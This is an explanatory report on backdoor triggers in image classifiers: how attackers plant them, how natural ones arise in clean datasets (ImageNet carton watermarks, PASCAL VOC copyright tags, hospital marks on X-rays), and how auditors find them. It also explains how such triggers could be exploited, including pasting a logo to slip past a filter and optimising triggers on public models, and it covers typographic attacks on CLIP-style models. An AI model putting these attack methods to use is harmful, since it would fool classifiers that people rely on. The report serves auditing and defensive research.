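# Backdoor-like triggers that occur naturally in clean image datasets

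## What a backdoor trigger is, and how clean data can produce one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "deer". Developers train the classifier, also called the model, on a dataset of labeled pictures. For each picture, the model gives every label a probability. A loss function turns the probability of the correct label into a penalty, which is smaller when that probability is higher. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average penalty. This procedure doesn't restrict the model to the parts of a picture that a person would look at. If a watermark in the corner tends to appear in pictures with a particular label, the model can lower the loss by using the watermark, just as it can by using the object's shape.

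A backdoor trigger is a fixed change to a picture, e.g., a sticker or a small pattern of pixels, that moves a model's prediction to one particular class, called the target class, on many different pictures. Researchers first studied triggers as attacks, in which somebody tampers with the training data so that the model responds to a mark of the attacker's choosing. Later work found triggers that also work on clean models, i.e., models trained in the ordinary way on a dataset no attacker had altered. This report uses "natural trigger" for what the literature variously calls "natural backdoors", "inherent backdoors" and "statistical adversaries". Natural triggers make it harder to vouch for a dataset or a model, because they can exist even when nobody has tampered with the data.

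### The planted backdoor

The standard example of a backdoor trigger comes from *BadNets* (2017), a paper on outsourced model training. *BadNets* built a classifier for US street signs that identified stop signs as speed limit signs when a special sticker was on them. Such a network reaches state-of-the-art accuracy on the user's own training and validation images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the backdoor. After the network was retrained for another task, the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

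In the simplest version the attacker takes some training pictures, stamps a small square on each, changes their labels to the target class and puts them back among the rest. Training then runs as usual. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write the stamping as

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * d

Here x is the original picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and x' is the stamped one. The pattern d (δ in the paper) is a grid of the same size that holds the colours of the square. The mask m, also a grid of that size, has values between 0 and 1 that set where the pattern goes and how opaque it is. The asterisk means multiplication pixel by pixel. A pixel keeps its original value where m is 0, takes the pattern's value where m is 1, and is a mix of the two in between. For example, with m = 0.25, a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 under a white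 pattern of brightness 1.0 comes out at 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4. A half-transparent watermark mixes with a picture in the same way, so the formula covers both planted squares and agency logos.

Backdoor attacks vary in how many triggers they use and in whether the attacker changes labels. The TrojAI research programme put up to four triggers into a single model, each with its own source class and target class, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker stamps pictures and changes their labels, from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker stamps pictures but leaves the labels alone. The obvious way to carry out a clean-label attack is to stamp pictures that already belong to the target class. The resulting dataset has correct labels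 and a mark on pictures from one class, as can also happen in data that nobody has tampered with.

### The same rule without an attacker

Suppose a marketplace collects 10,000 pictures of household goods, 1,000 for each of ten classes. Of the kettle pictures, 300 come from a stock agency that prints a small white logo in the lower right corner. Nine pictures in other classes also carry the logo, so 300 of the 309 pictures with the logo, or 97%, show kettles. Nobody planned this correlation, which arose because the agency had a good kettle photographer.

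The usual loss for a picture, the cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. For example, a picture from the agency might show a kettle from above on a crowded worktop. If the model uses shape alone and gives "kettle" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it also uses the logo and the probability rises to 0.97, the loss falls to 0.03. Using the logo raises the loss on the nine logo pictures of other goods, but kettles outnumber them by more than thirty to one. Training therefore favours weights that detect the logo, which is easy to learn because it is the same handful of pixels in the same place every time, while kettles come in many shapes and colours.

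The logo is a spurious feature, a property that is correlated with a label in the dataset but isn't part of what the label means. A model that relies on it uses a shortcut. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut. If the marketplace holds out a random tenth of its collection for testing, the logo is correlated with kettles there too, and the shortcut may even raise the score.

A mark that predicts the label can become a trigger only if the model can detect it. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed this with an artificial mark on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered two pixels at the centre of each 3 and 7, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels always identifies the digit, though neither pixel carries any information by itself. A linear model, which can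 only add up weighted pixels, did not use the mark. A quadratic model, which can multiply pairs of pixels, came to depend on it. Changing the signs of those two pixels was enough to fool the quadratic model but not the linear one. Whether a mark in the data becomes a trigger therefore depends partly on the architecture, so an audit of the data alone cannot determine this.

The logo also differs from the planted square in how the training pictures are labeled when the mark and the object conflict. In a dirty-label attack, the label matches the mark, so a stop sign with a sticker on it is labeled "speed limit". The marketplace's data contain only nine such conflicts, and in those the label matches the object. Ordinary training can still lead the model to treat the logo as evidence for "kettle", but the data barely determine how much that evidence counts against a plainly visible toaster. The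 logo might override the toaster, or it might change the prediction only when the object is unclear.

The attack success rate is the share of pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is on them. If the marketplace stamps the logo on 1,000 pictures of toasters, irons and other products, and the model calls 400 of them kettles, the rate is 40%. If the model had already called 40 of them kettles before the stamping, the stamp accounts for a net increase of 36 percentage points. Not all published rates use this denominator. Tao and colleagues, for instance, divide by the whole test set when a trigger is meant to work on every class. With ten balanced classes, a trigger that had no effect would still score about 10%, because the count includes pictures that belong to the target class.

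### Four properties, in words and in symbols

*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the 2024 version of the same study by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, defines a backdoor vulnerability without reference to how it arose. Let f be the model, x a picture, y its label, L the loss, and E the average over pictures of the kind the model is meant for. The trigger is a function g that takes a picture and returns an altered one. The stamping formula with a fixed m and d is one such function.

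The model must first be good at its job, a property that Tao and colleagues call functionality:

E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ η

where η is a small threshold. A model that calls everything a kettle has no backdoor, it is merely bad. The next condition combines two properties, exploitability (the altered picture gets the intended wrong label) and trigger uniformity (one and the same g does this for most pictures):

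E[L(f(g(x)), yₜ)] ≤ τ

Here yₜ is the target class and the average runs over pictures of a victim class yᵥ. The loss is small only if the model confidently gives the altered pictures the label yₜ. For a universal attack, which is meant to work on everything, the average runs over pictures of all classes; an attack on one victim class is label-specific. The last property is human perception stability:

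E[L(f⁽ʰ⁾(g(x)), f⁽ʰ⁾(x))] ≤ γ

The function f⁽ʰ⁾ stands for the judgement of a person, who must give the altered picture the same label as the original, even if they notice the change. For example, a person can see a yellow square on a photograph of a dog and still label it a dog. This requirement is weaker than the invisibility often required in work on adversarial attacks, so it allows much larger changes.

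The agency logo easily meets the last condition, and the marketplace's model presumably meets the first. Whether the logo counts as a backdoor therefore depends on the middle condition, and the definition leaves room for choice there because η, τ and γ have no fixed values. If τ is small, a logo that changes the model's label for 40% of toaster images probably isn't a backdoor under the definition, though a marketplace that relies on the model might still consider it one.

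Nobody can write down f⁽ʰ⁾, so in practice Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on distance. They require Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β, where h converts a picture into a description that g should leave nearly unchanged, Φ measures the distance between two descriptions, and β is the largest distance allowed. For a stamped patch, h returns the picture itself and Φ counts the altered pixels. For an Instagram-style colour filter, which changes every pixel, h extracts style statistics.

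### Where a natural trigger comes from, and what it is evidence of

The definition covers natural triggers that researchers arrive at in quite different ways, and for someone auditing a dataset the differences are large.

Some triggers are marks that people can see in the training pictures, like the logo. The auditor can open the files, count the marks, see which supplier the pictures came from and state the association as a number (300 of 309). This is direct evidence about the data but not about any model, since a model may not use the mark, as the linear model did not in the experiment of Tramèr and colleagues, or may give it little weight. Only inserting the mark into other pictures and counting the resulting predictions can show whether a model relies on it.

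A direction computed from dataset statistics needs no visible mark to start from. In its plainest form the recipe is to average all the pictures in one class, average all those in another, and subtract. Tramèr and colleagues did this for the 3s and 7s of the ordinary MNIST. With half the difference between the two averages as

δ = ½ (E₊[x] − E₋[x])

where the signs stand for the two classes, they scaled δ to a fixed length and added it to each picture with the sign that pushes towards the other digit. No model enters into the calculation. The shift nevertheless hurt every model they tried. A linear model fell from 98.2% accuracy to 39%, a quadratic one from 99.3% to 51%, a fully connected deep network from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network, the type in common use for photographs at the time, from 99.9% to 76%. The correct labels remained obvious to a person, although some pictures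 showed a faint ghost of another digit.

Statistics of the data alone can therefore yield a change that works on several models. But the ghost digit mainly reflects the difference in shape between sevens and threes, which is what the labels are about. The difference between class averages mixes this legitimate evidence with whatever else goes along with the class. Two classes of small grey digits are also an easy case. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, for patterns strongly linked to certain labels, and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. They report that the remaining signals shifted predictions in predictable ways, were more targeted than generic image corruptions, and worked across different architectures. This transfer makes it less likely that the effect is a quirk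 of one model, but it does not show an auditor which photographs, or which supplier, the signal came from.

The remaining route, called trigger inversion, starts from a trained model and uses optimisation to search for a small change to the picture that makes the model predict a chosen class. Tao and colleagues ran such searches on dozens of clean models and found at least one trigger in each. One model was a standard VGG16 network downloaded from the official site of the software library PyTorch. On this model, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels on a 224 × 224 picture produced the target class for 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They compared it with a planted patch from a poisoned model, which was about 48 × 48 pixels, nearly five times the area.

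A result like this is strong evidence that somebody could exploit the model, but weak evidence about the dataset. The optimiser could return any pattern that worked, even if no training picture contained anything like it. The pattern may exaggerate a real regularity in the data, combine several, or take advantage of how the architecture processes edges. Tao and colleagues suspect spurious features in the data, partly because such triggers often carry over between models trained on the same dataset. That is a reasonable inference, but the cause was not observed directly, as the 300 logos were.

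### What a natural trigger is not

An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The usual methods compute the alteration for one picture at a time, by finding the small change to its pixels that would raise the loss fastest. The same alteration may do nothing to a different picture. A trigger has to work on many pictures without being recomputed for each one (some planted triggers do vary from picture to picture, but a single fixed function generates them all). Steering one picture into the target class therefore proves little. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that, on models with planted backdoors, a standard attack aimed at the backdoor's target class succeeded at high rates in many configurations. That success alone could not show whether the alteration worked in the same way as the original trigger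 or was an arbitrary adversarial example that happened to land in the same class.

Universal adversarial perturbations are much closer relatives. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, nearly invisible pattern v can change a network's prediction on most natural images, and that the patterns carry over to some extent between architectures. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the two conditions, which in the notation used above are

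‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P[f(x + v) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − q

i.e., the pattern must be no larger than ξ by some measure of size, and the prediction must change on all but a fraction q of pictures. The difference from a trigger is that the new prediction may be anything at all, where a trigger must produce yₜ. Tao and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the two apart, along with the restriction to small changes added directly to the pixels, which excludes opaque patches and colour filters.

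In practice the distinction is less sharp than the formulas suggest, because universal perturbations tend to push images towards particular classes even when no target class was chosen. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, offer an explanation. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and plotted its score for a class as they added more or less of a fixed pattern to a picture. The curve had much the same shape whichever picture they started from. One pattern, which they describe as "stray gashes", turned a bird into a frog as its strength grew. If the score for "frog" depends on the amount of a pattern and hardly at all on the rest of the picture, then adding that pattern will push many pictures towards "frog", so it effectively acts as a trigger. Jetley and colleagues also found that networks are most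 vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify, so an auditor who finds such a direction should not assume that the model could do without it.

Features that really belong to the target class should also be distinguished from triggers. If antlers are pasted onto a photograph of a horse, a model may answer "deer". So might a person, at least for a moment, because antlers are part of what makes a deer recognisable, so the model has not taken a shortcut. The requirement that human judgement stay unchanged should exclude such cases, but they sometimes pass the distance limit that replaces it in practice. Tao and colleagues tested several triggers, including the composite trigger, which fills half of the picture with content from another image. It had an average success rate of 99.95% on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, which they say is not surprising. One of the halves that their search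 produced resembled part of an aeroplane. Finding an aeroplane in such a picture does not seem to be a weakness in a model, and figures for composite triggers arguably should not count as evidence that clean models have backdoors.

Many features fall somewhere between antlers and logos. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without strong assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a feature. It gives the "tennis ball" class of ImageNet as a case where a small change to a picture is enough to produce the label.

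*Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* uses "natural" in a different sense. Its "natural backdoor datasets" are sets of existing photographs in which some everyday object already appears beside the labelled objects. Careful relabelling makes these photographs usable for training a backdoor. The everyday object appears in them naturally, but the trigger is planted in this report's terms because someone changes the labels.

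### Who can exploit one

To plant a trigger, an attacker needs access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's weights. A natural trigger requires only some knowledge and the ability to alter a picture before the model receives it. The amount of knowledge needed depends on where the trigger came from.

An attacker needs very little to exploit a visible mark. Suppose the marketplace uses its model to hold back listings for knives. A seller who has noticed that pictures with the agency's logo pass as kettles can paste the logo on a photograph of a knife, without writing code or ever having seen the model or the training data. An attacker who instead uses a direction computed from dataset statistics needs a labelled copy of the training data or of a similar enough dataset, which is not hard to get for a public collection such as ImageNet.

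Optimising a trigger pattern requires a model to search against. Tao and colleagues assume the attacker has the clean model and a small set of pictures; for most trigger types they used 300 pictures for ImageNet models and 100 for CIFAR-10 models. The attacker may not even need the victim's own model. In a scenario from *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025), the attacker knows only the architecture of the victim's classifier, gets a model of the same design from a public repository, and optimises small or nearly invisible triggers on that model. The paper reports high attack success rates on traffic signs and other tasks, with the classifier's weights unchanged.

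The harm does not require an attacker either. If the stock agency later prints the same logo on photos of toasters, the marketplace's model may classify them as kettles.

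## Finding visible marks: watermarks, source tags and labels on scans

The logo on the marketplace's kettles would be easy to find if somebody looked for it, but people who check a dataset usually check the labels, and the pictures with the logo are correctly labeled as kettles. A similar mark went unnoticed for almost a decade in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs in twenty object classes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that about 20% of the dataset's horse pictures carried a legible copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left.

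### Reading the files and grouping them by source

The easiest searches need no model of the dataset's classes. An auditor can run a text detector, a program that draws a box around any lettering in a picture, and count how many pictures in each class have lettering in roughly the same place. If the marketplace's logo contains the agency's name, the detector would find it in 30% of kettle pictures (300 of 1,000) and 0.1% of the others (9 of 9,000). A text detector would miss a logo without words, so a detector trained on watermarks may do better. *An End-to-End Solution for Effectively Demoting Watermarked Images in Image Search* (2019) describes one, built so that a search engine could rank watermarked pictures lower. Its data included about 650,000 watermarked images from the web, many from stock photo sites.

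The auditor can also group the pictures by supplier, uploader or web domain and compare the labels in each group with those of the whole collection. Kettles make up 10% of the marketplace's pictures but 97% of those with the agency's logo. If kettles are as common among the agency's other pictures, the auditor could tell from the supplier column alone that something is wrong. Laying twenty of the agency's pictures side by side would then probably reveal the logo.

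Datasets collected from the web have often lost this information, but the marks sometimes preserve it. In ImageNet's "carton" class, many pictures have Chinese characters across the middle, and a domain name or timestamp often appears in the lower right corner, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022).

Both searches return many harmless candidates. Pictures of websites and book covers normally contain text, and a supplier may specialise in kettles without marking its pictures. The auditor also cannot tell from either search whether a trained model uses the mark.

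### Heat maps and the PASCAL VOC horses

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to a prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's score for a class and divides it up backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If Rⱼ is the share that has reached unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, then unit i receives

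Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, suppose a unit with a share of 6 had two inputs, which contributed 2 and 1. They receive 4 and 2. Nothing is lost along the way, so the pixel shares add up to the original score. (Older methods, based on gradients, measure how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, which is a different question.)

The team compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on PASCAL VOC pictures. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that turns small patches of a picture into statistics and passes those to a linear model. The two seemed about equally good on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest) of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. But the network's heat maps showed the horse and rider as most relevant,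 while the Fisher vector classifier's showed the lower left corner, where the tag was.

Editing the pictures confirmed this. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from car to horse. At least in this model, a tag that appeared on a fifth of one class's pictures was enough to override a plainly visible object. These tests used individual pictures, so they don't give an attack success rate.

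Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the design of the older Fisher vector classifier. It divides each picture into regions and keeps separate statistics for each, so its linear model can give the lower left corner its own weight. There was a hint of the problem in the accuracy scores, where the classifier trailed the network by 12 percentage points on average over all classes but by only 1 on horses. However, it also matched the network on chairs and sofas, so an auditor who investigated every unusually small gap would waste a lot of time.

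The same experiment shows that heat maps can be ambiguous, because they mark where the relevant pixels are but not what is there. Averaged over all pictures of a class, the Fisher vector classifier's maps for boats and for horses were both brightest near the bottom, for boats because of the water and for horses largely because of the tag. A viewer can learn this only by going back to the photographs. If a dataset includes boxes drawn around the objects, one can rank the classes automatically by dividing the average relevance of pixels outside the boxes by the average inside. A high ratio suggests reliance on context, which includes water and sky as well as tags.

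A heat map that looks fine is also weak evidence that a model is fine. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) note that earlier studies had mixed success detecting spurious features with such methods. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) cite work in which researchers manipulated a model so that its maps became arbitrary while its predictions stayed the same. Clever Hans, named in this title and the earlier one, was a horse that appeared to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

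### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, because nobody can carefully inspect thousands of heat maps. It sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. SpRAy computes a heat map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size, and links each map to those most similar to it. It then uses the pattern of links to calculate a series of numbers called eigenvalues. If the maps form, for example, four well separated groups, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. The position of this jump suggests how many groups there are, and its size suggests how distinct they are.

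SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse images into four groups. In one, the relevant region was a horse and rider, and in another it was hurdles and similar equipment. The other two centred on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, presumably because resizing maps of different shapes to the same size puts the tag in different places.

SpRAy also showed that the neural network had learned to use the padding in aeroplane pictures, which the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps for all twenty classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the team had filled the margins of the others by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this produced margins of plain blue sky. Changing the way the margins were filled had a strong effect on the network's output. These margins don't exist in the original files, so an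 auditor should look at the pictures as the model receives them, after all cropping and padding.

ImageNet has a thousand classes, so even comparing the eigenvalues by hand takes too long. Anders and colleagues automated that step by scoring each class on how cleanly its maps separate into groups. The score is the distance between groups relative to the spread within them, averaged over several ways of dividing the maps. The auditor then starts with the highest-scoring classes.

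Some marks will probably still be hard to find this way. If a watermark appears in a different place in every picture, the maps may not be similar enough to form a group. If nearly every picture in a class has the mark, there may be one large group and no gap. A person must also recognise what the pictures in a group share, and Anders and colleagues acknowledge that success in reading such maps depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the field.

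### The carton watermark

The best measured natural mark is the watermark on ImageNet's carton pictures. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that "many" training pictures in the class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre. The watermark names a carton factory or a contact person there, so the correlation probably arises because factories post watermarked pictures of their products online. Heat maps for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, highlighted the watermark when the model predicted "carton".

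Chinese watermarks seem to be rare across ImageNet as a whole. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) started from a public sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and excluded only two because they already had Chinese watermarks. Someone browsing the dataset at random would probably not notice the problem.

None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, so the shortcut cannot raise the score there. ResNet-50 got only 48% of them right, compared with 76% across all classes. Cartons may be hard to recognise for other reasons too, but a class with an unexpectedly low score is a sensible place to look for this kind of shortcut.

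To measure the dependence, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a half-transparent white watermark across the middle of every picture. The text is the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points. But on cartons, ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 40 points and the average model's by 26.7. Since the watermark made cartons much easier to recognise despite covering part of every picture, it must be acting as evidence for that class.

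But the watermark is a weaker trigger than the fall in accuracy suggests. Over all validation pictures, ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. With an average that low, at most about 15% of the pictures can have received a carton probability above one half, so much of the lost accuracy must have come from other wrong labels. Anders and colleagues also observe that natural marks influence a model less than planted triggers do, because natural marks seldom conflict with the object in training.

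The supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), helps to separate the effect of covering the picture from the learned link to cartons. It gives ResNet-50's results for watermarks with other wording and in other scripts:

| Text of the watermark | Change in accuracy, all classes (points) | Change in accuracy, cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
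| Korean, "shortcut" repeated | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| Latin letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

The English word and the Chinese numbers reduced overall accuracy by about the same amount, but the Chinese numbers helped far more with cartons. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content. That seems right about the text's meaning, since none of the wordings here match the factories' own. But the text's shapes clearly matter, and they note in the supplement that the effect grows as the text looks more like the marks in the training pictures. The carton column is based on only 50 pictures, so each picture accounts for 2 points and the difference between +4 and +8 means very little.

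Bykov and colleagues stamped random seven-character strings on 998 pictures, using Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and digits, and tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet. For each class they computed the AUC, the chance that a random stamped picture gets a higher score for that class than a random unstamped one, so 0.5 means the stamp makes no difference. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits raised the scores of classes where text is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters gave much higher AUCs, for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton".

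In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese characters. These classes are best treated as candidates for insertion tests, which add the characters to pictures from other classes and measure how the predictions change. Sensitivity alone does not show that the characters trigger a class, because the measure also counts classes whose scores fall when the characters appear, and because a score can rise consistently without ever becoming the highest.

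### Watermarks and written words in newer models

Larger models with more training data were less affected by the carton watermark, though Li and colleagues found none that was unaffected. They also tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns from web pictures and their captions and can label a picture by comparing it with class names. For one CLIP model, the watermark lowered overall accuracy by 4.4 points and raised accuracy on cartons by 12 points, or six of the 50 carton pictures. The model's average carton probability over all pictures changed by only 0.01 points, so the watermark would be nearly useless as a trigger against it.

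Two CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of web pictures, depended more clearly on the watermark. It raised their carton probability on real cartons by 12 to 14 points, compared with less than 2 for the first model. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too, which may well explain the difference.

Those results date from 2022, and more recent watermark tests mostly add the mark to the training data on purpose. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit the internal representations of image models, uses ten ImageNet classes and stamps each training picture with a watermark for its class to make the model more sensitive to watermarks. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) pastes birds onto photographs of land or water and adds the words "© PHOTOSTOCK", with the background matching the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these pictures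 got 98.9% right on test pictures with the same correlations but only 66.5% in the worst group, and it relied on both the background and the watermark. The benchmark also confirms that removing one shortcut can strengthen the other. These tests show that image models still readily learn marks that help predict the label, but they don't show which marks a particular encoder has already picked up from its own training data.

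Vision-language models such as CLIP, which are trained on images and text together, raise a further difficulty because they can recognize words in images. *SCAM* (2025) tested how well CLIP and similar models pick the right class name for photographs of an object beside a note with a misleading word on it. Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. The drop depended on the area of the note but had no noticeable relation to model size. Adding the text digitally had similar effects to photographing a real note, so digital overlays appear to be a fair substitute.

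A misleading word can also disrupt a prediction without steering it. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) tested pictures with 579 ImageNet class names written on them and reported two success rates. The untargeted rate counts successful attacks regardless of which label is predicted, while the targeted rate counts only pictures whose top label becomes the word written on them. Only the targeted rate measures a trigger in the sense used here. *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025) tested four vision-language models of another type, which reply in words, and found that watermarks interfered to varying degrees with their answers to questions about documents. This is also disruption rather than a push towards one answer.

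These effects can occur without a correlation between a label and a particular mark. A model that can read the word "kettle" may answer "kettle" even if no kettle picture in its training data had a logo. If the marketplace moves to a vision-language model and tests it by adding the agency's logo to pictures of toasters, it should also test a logo of the same size with an unrelated word in it. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model learned something about the agency or just read the text.

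### Neural principal components and Spurious ImageNet

The searches so far began with a class or a mark that somebody already had reason to examine. Neuhaus and colleagues set out to go through all thousand ImageNet classes. Near its output, a classifier describes each picture by a long list of numbers (2,048 in their ResNet-50). To get the score for class k, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products, plus a constant. The researchers kept the products separate:

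ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list for picture x, wₖ holds the weights for class k, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. They then applied principal component analysis to the products for all training pictures of the class. This standard method finds combinations of numbers that rise and fall together from picture to picture. If some hummingbird pictures contain a bird feeder and others don't, the products that respond to feeders vary together, and one component may come to represent "feeder".

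The score for a class is then a constant plus the sum of the contributions of its components. If v is component l (a list of 2,048 numbers of total length 1), ψ̄ₖ is the average of ψₖ over the class, and s is the sum of the entries of v, the contribution is

αₗ(x) = s · ⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, v⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The auditor can therefore sort the training pictures by how much "feeder" adds to their hummingbird score.

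For each component, the method also starts from a plain grey picture and changes it, within a limit, to make αₗ as large as possible. If the result looks like a feeder without a bird, and the model classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone may be enough to produce the label. In an ordinary network this step would yield meaningless noise, so Neuhaus and colleagues used a model trained to resist adversarial changes. Because the resulting picture is produced by optimisation, it would be poor evidence about the data by itself, so the reviewer also saw the five training pictures with the highest αₗ and their heat maps.

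For each class, the reviewer examined ten components, chosen from the 128 that varied most according to the model's confidence in the generated picture. The reviewer marked a component as spurious only if the same foreign object appeared in the generated picture and all five photographs, and the heat maps fell mainly outside the class object. Reviewing a class took about 45 seconds on average, and all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. A feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one was visible in another 15%.

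To check that these features matter, the team searched OpenImages, a separate collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures that showed the feature without the class object. They found pictures in which several models classified feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, and the models still labeled these pictures "hummingbird" although "bee" is an ImageNet class. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because the photographs were unedited and did not contain the object.

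Neuhaus and colleagues assembled such pictures into Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. For each feature, they ranked real pictures of the class and pictures with only the spurious feature by the probability the model gives to the class, then computed the AUC. A model that ignores the feature should score close to 1. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, and the much more accurate ConvNeXt-L averaged 0.803. A ConvNeXt-L first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with separate labels for feeders, flags and eucalyptus, averaged 0.910. The best of the large models trained on other web collections did about as well.

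These figures can be used to compare models, but they are not error rates for ordinary use, because the set includes only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers had already mistaken for the class.

The number of features found also depends on the reviewers' rules. An earlier search, Salient ImageNet, looked at single units instead of combinations and mainly checked whether heat maps fell outside the object. It reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes but missed the hummingbird feeder. Whatever the rules, reviewers also need to know the subject. Most people know that a feeder is not part of a hummingbird, but it may take a specialist to tell which shapes in a scan or satellite picture belong to the label.

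### Labels on X-rays and ink on skin

Chest X-rays often have lettering or metal markers near the edge, and these can differ between hospitals. Suppose 30% of the patients scanned at one hospital have pneumonia and 2% at another. A model that learns to recognise the first hospital's marker can predict pneumonia better than chance from the marker alone. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied how well pneumonia models generalise between hospital systems, using 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, including 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the detector generalised badly because the network had learned to identify the hospital. Bykov and colleagues cite the same study as an example of a model using patient information in the image.

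Models for COVID-19 had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a different source. Models trained on a second dataset, collected within a single region and expected to contain fewer shortcuts, also did well on its own test images and badly elsewhere. Such comparisons measure how much a model depends on the source as a whole, but they don't show which pixels are responsible. Removing a suspected mark is a more specific test. Li and colleagues cite COVID-19 models that became significantly worse after cues such as hospital tags were removed.

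In photographs of skin, the marks usually suspected are ink and rulers. Anders and colleagues applied their methods to the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesions, and Bykov and colleagues cite that work for skin cancer models that depend on pen markings. Such a correlation could arise if doctors draw around or measure lesions that look suspicious. The ink then carries real information about the diagnosis, because it reflects another doctor's opinion. Whether it counts as a spurious feature depends on what the model is for. A mole that a patient photographs at home has no such ink on it, so a model that relies on the ink could miss a melanoma.

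To judge how serious this is, an auditor needs to know what share of malignant and of benign pictures contain ink or a ruler, and how predictions change when the mark is added or removed. Adding the mark is usually the cleaner test because removing it means inventing new pixels. As Anders and colleagues point out about opaque watermarks, the image underneath is lost. If the ink crosses the lesion, the invented pixels may themselves affect the diagnosis.

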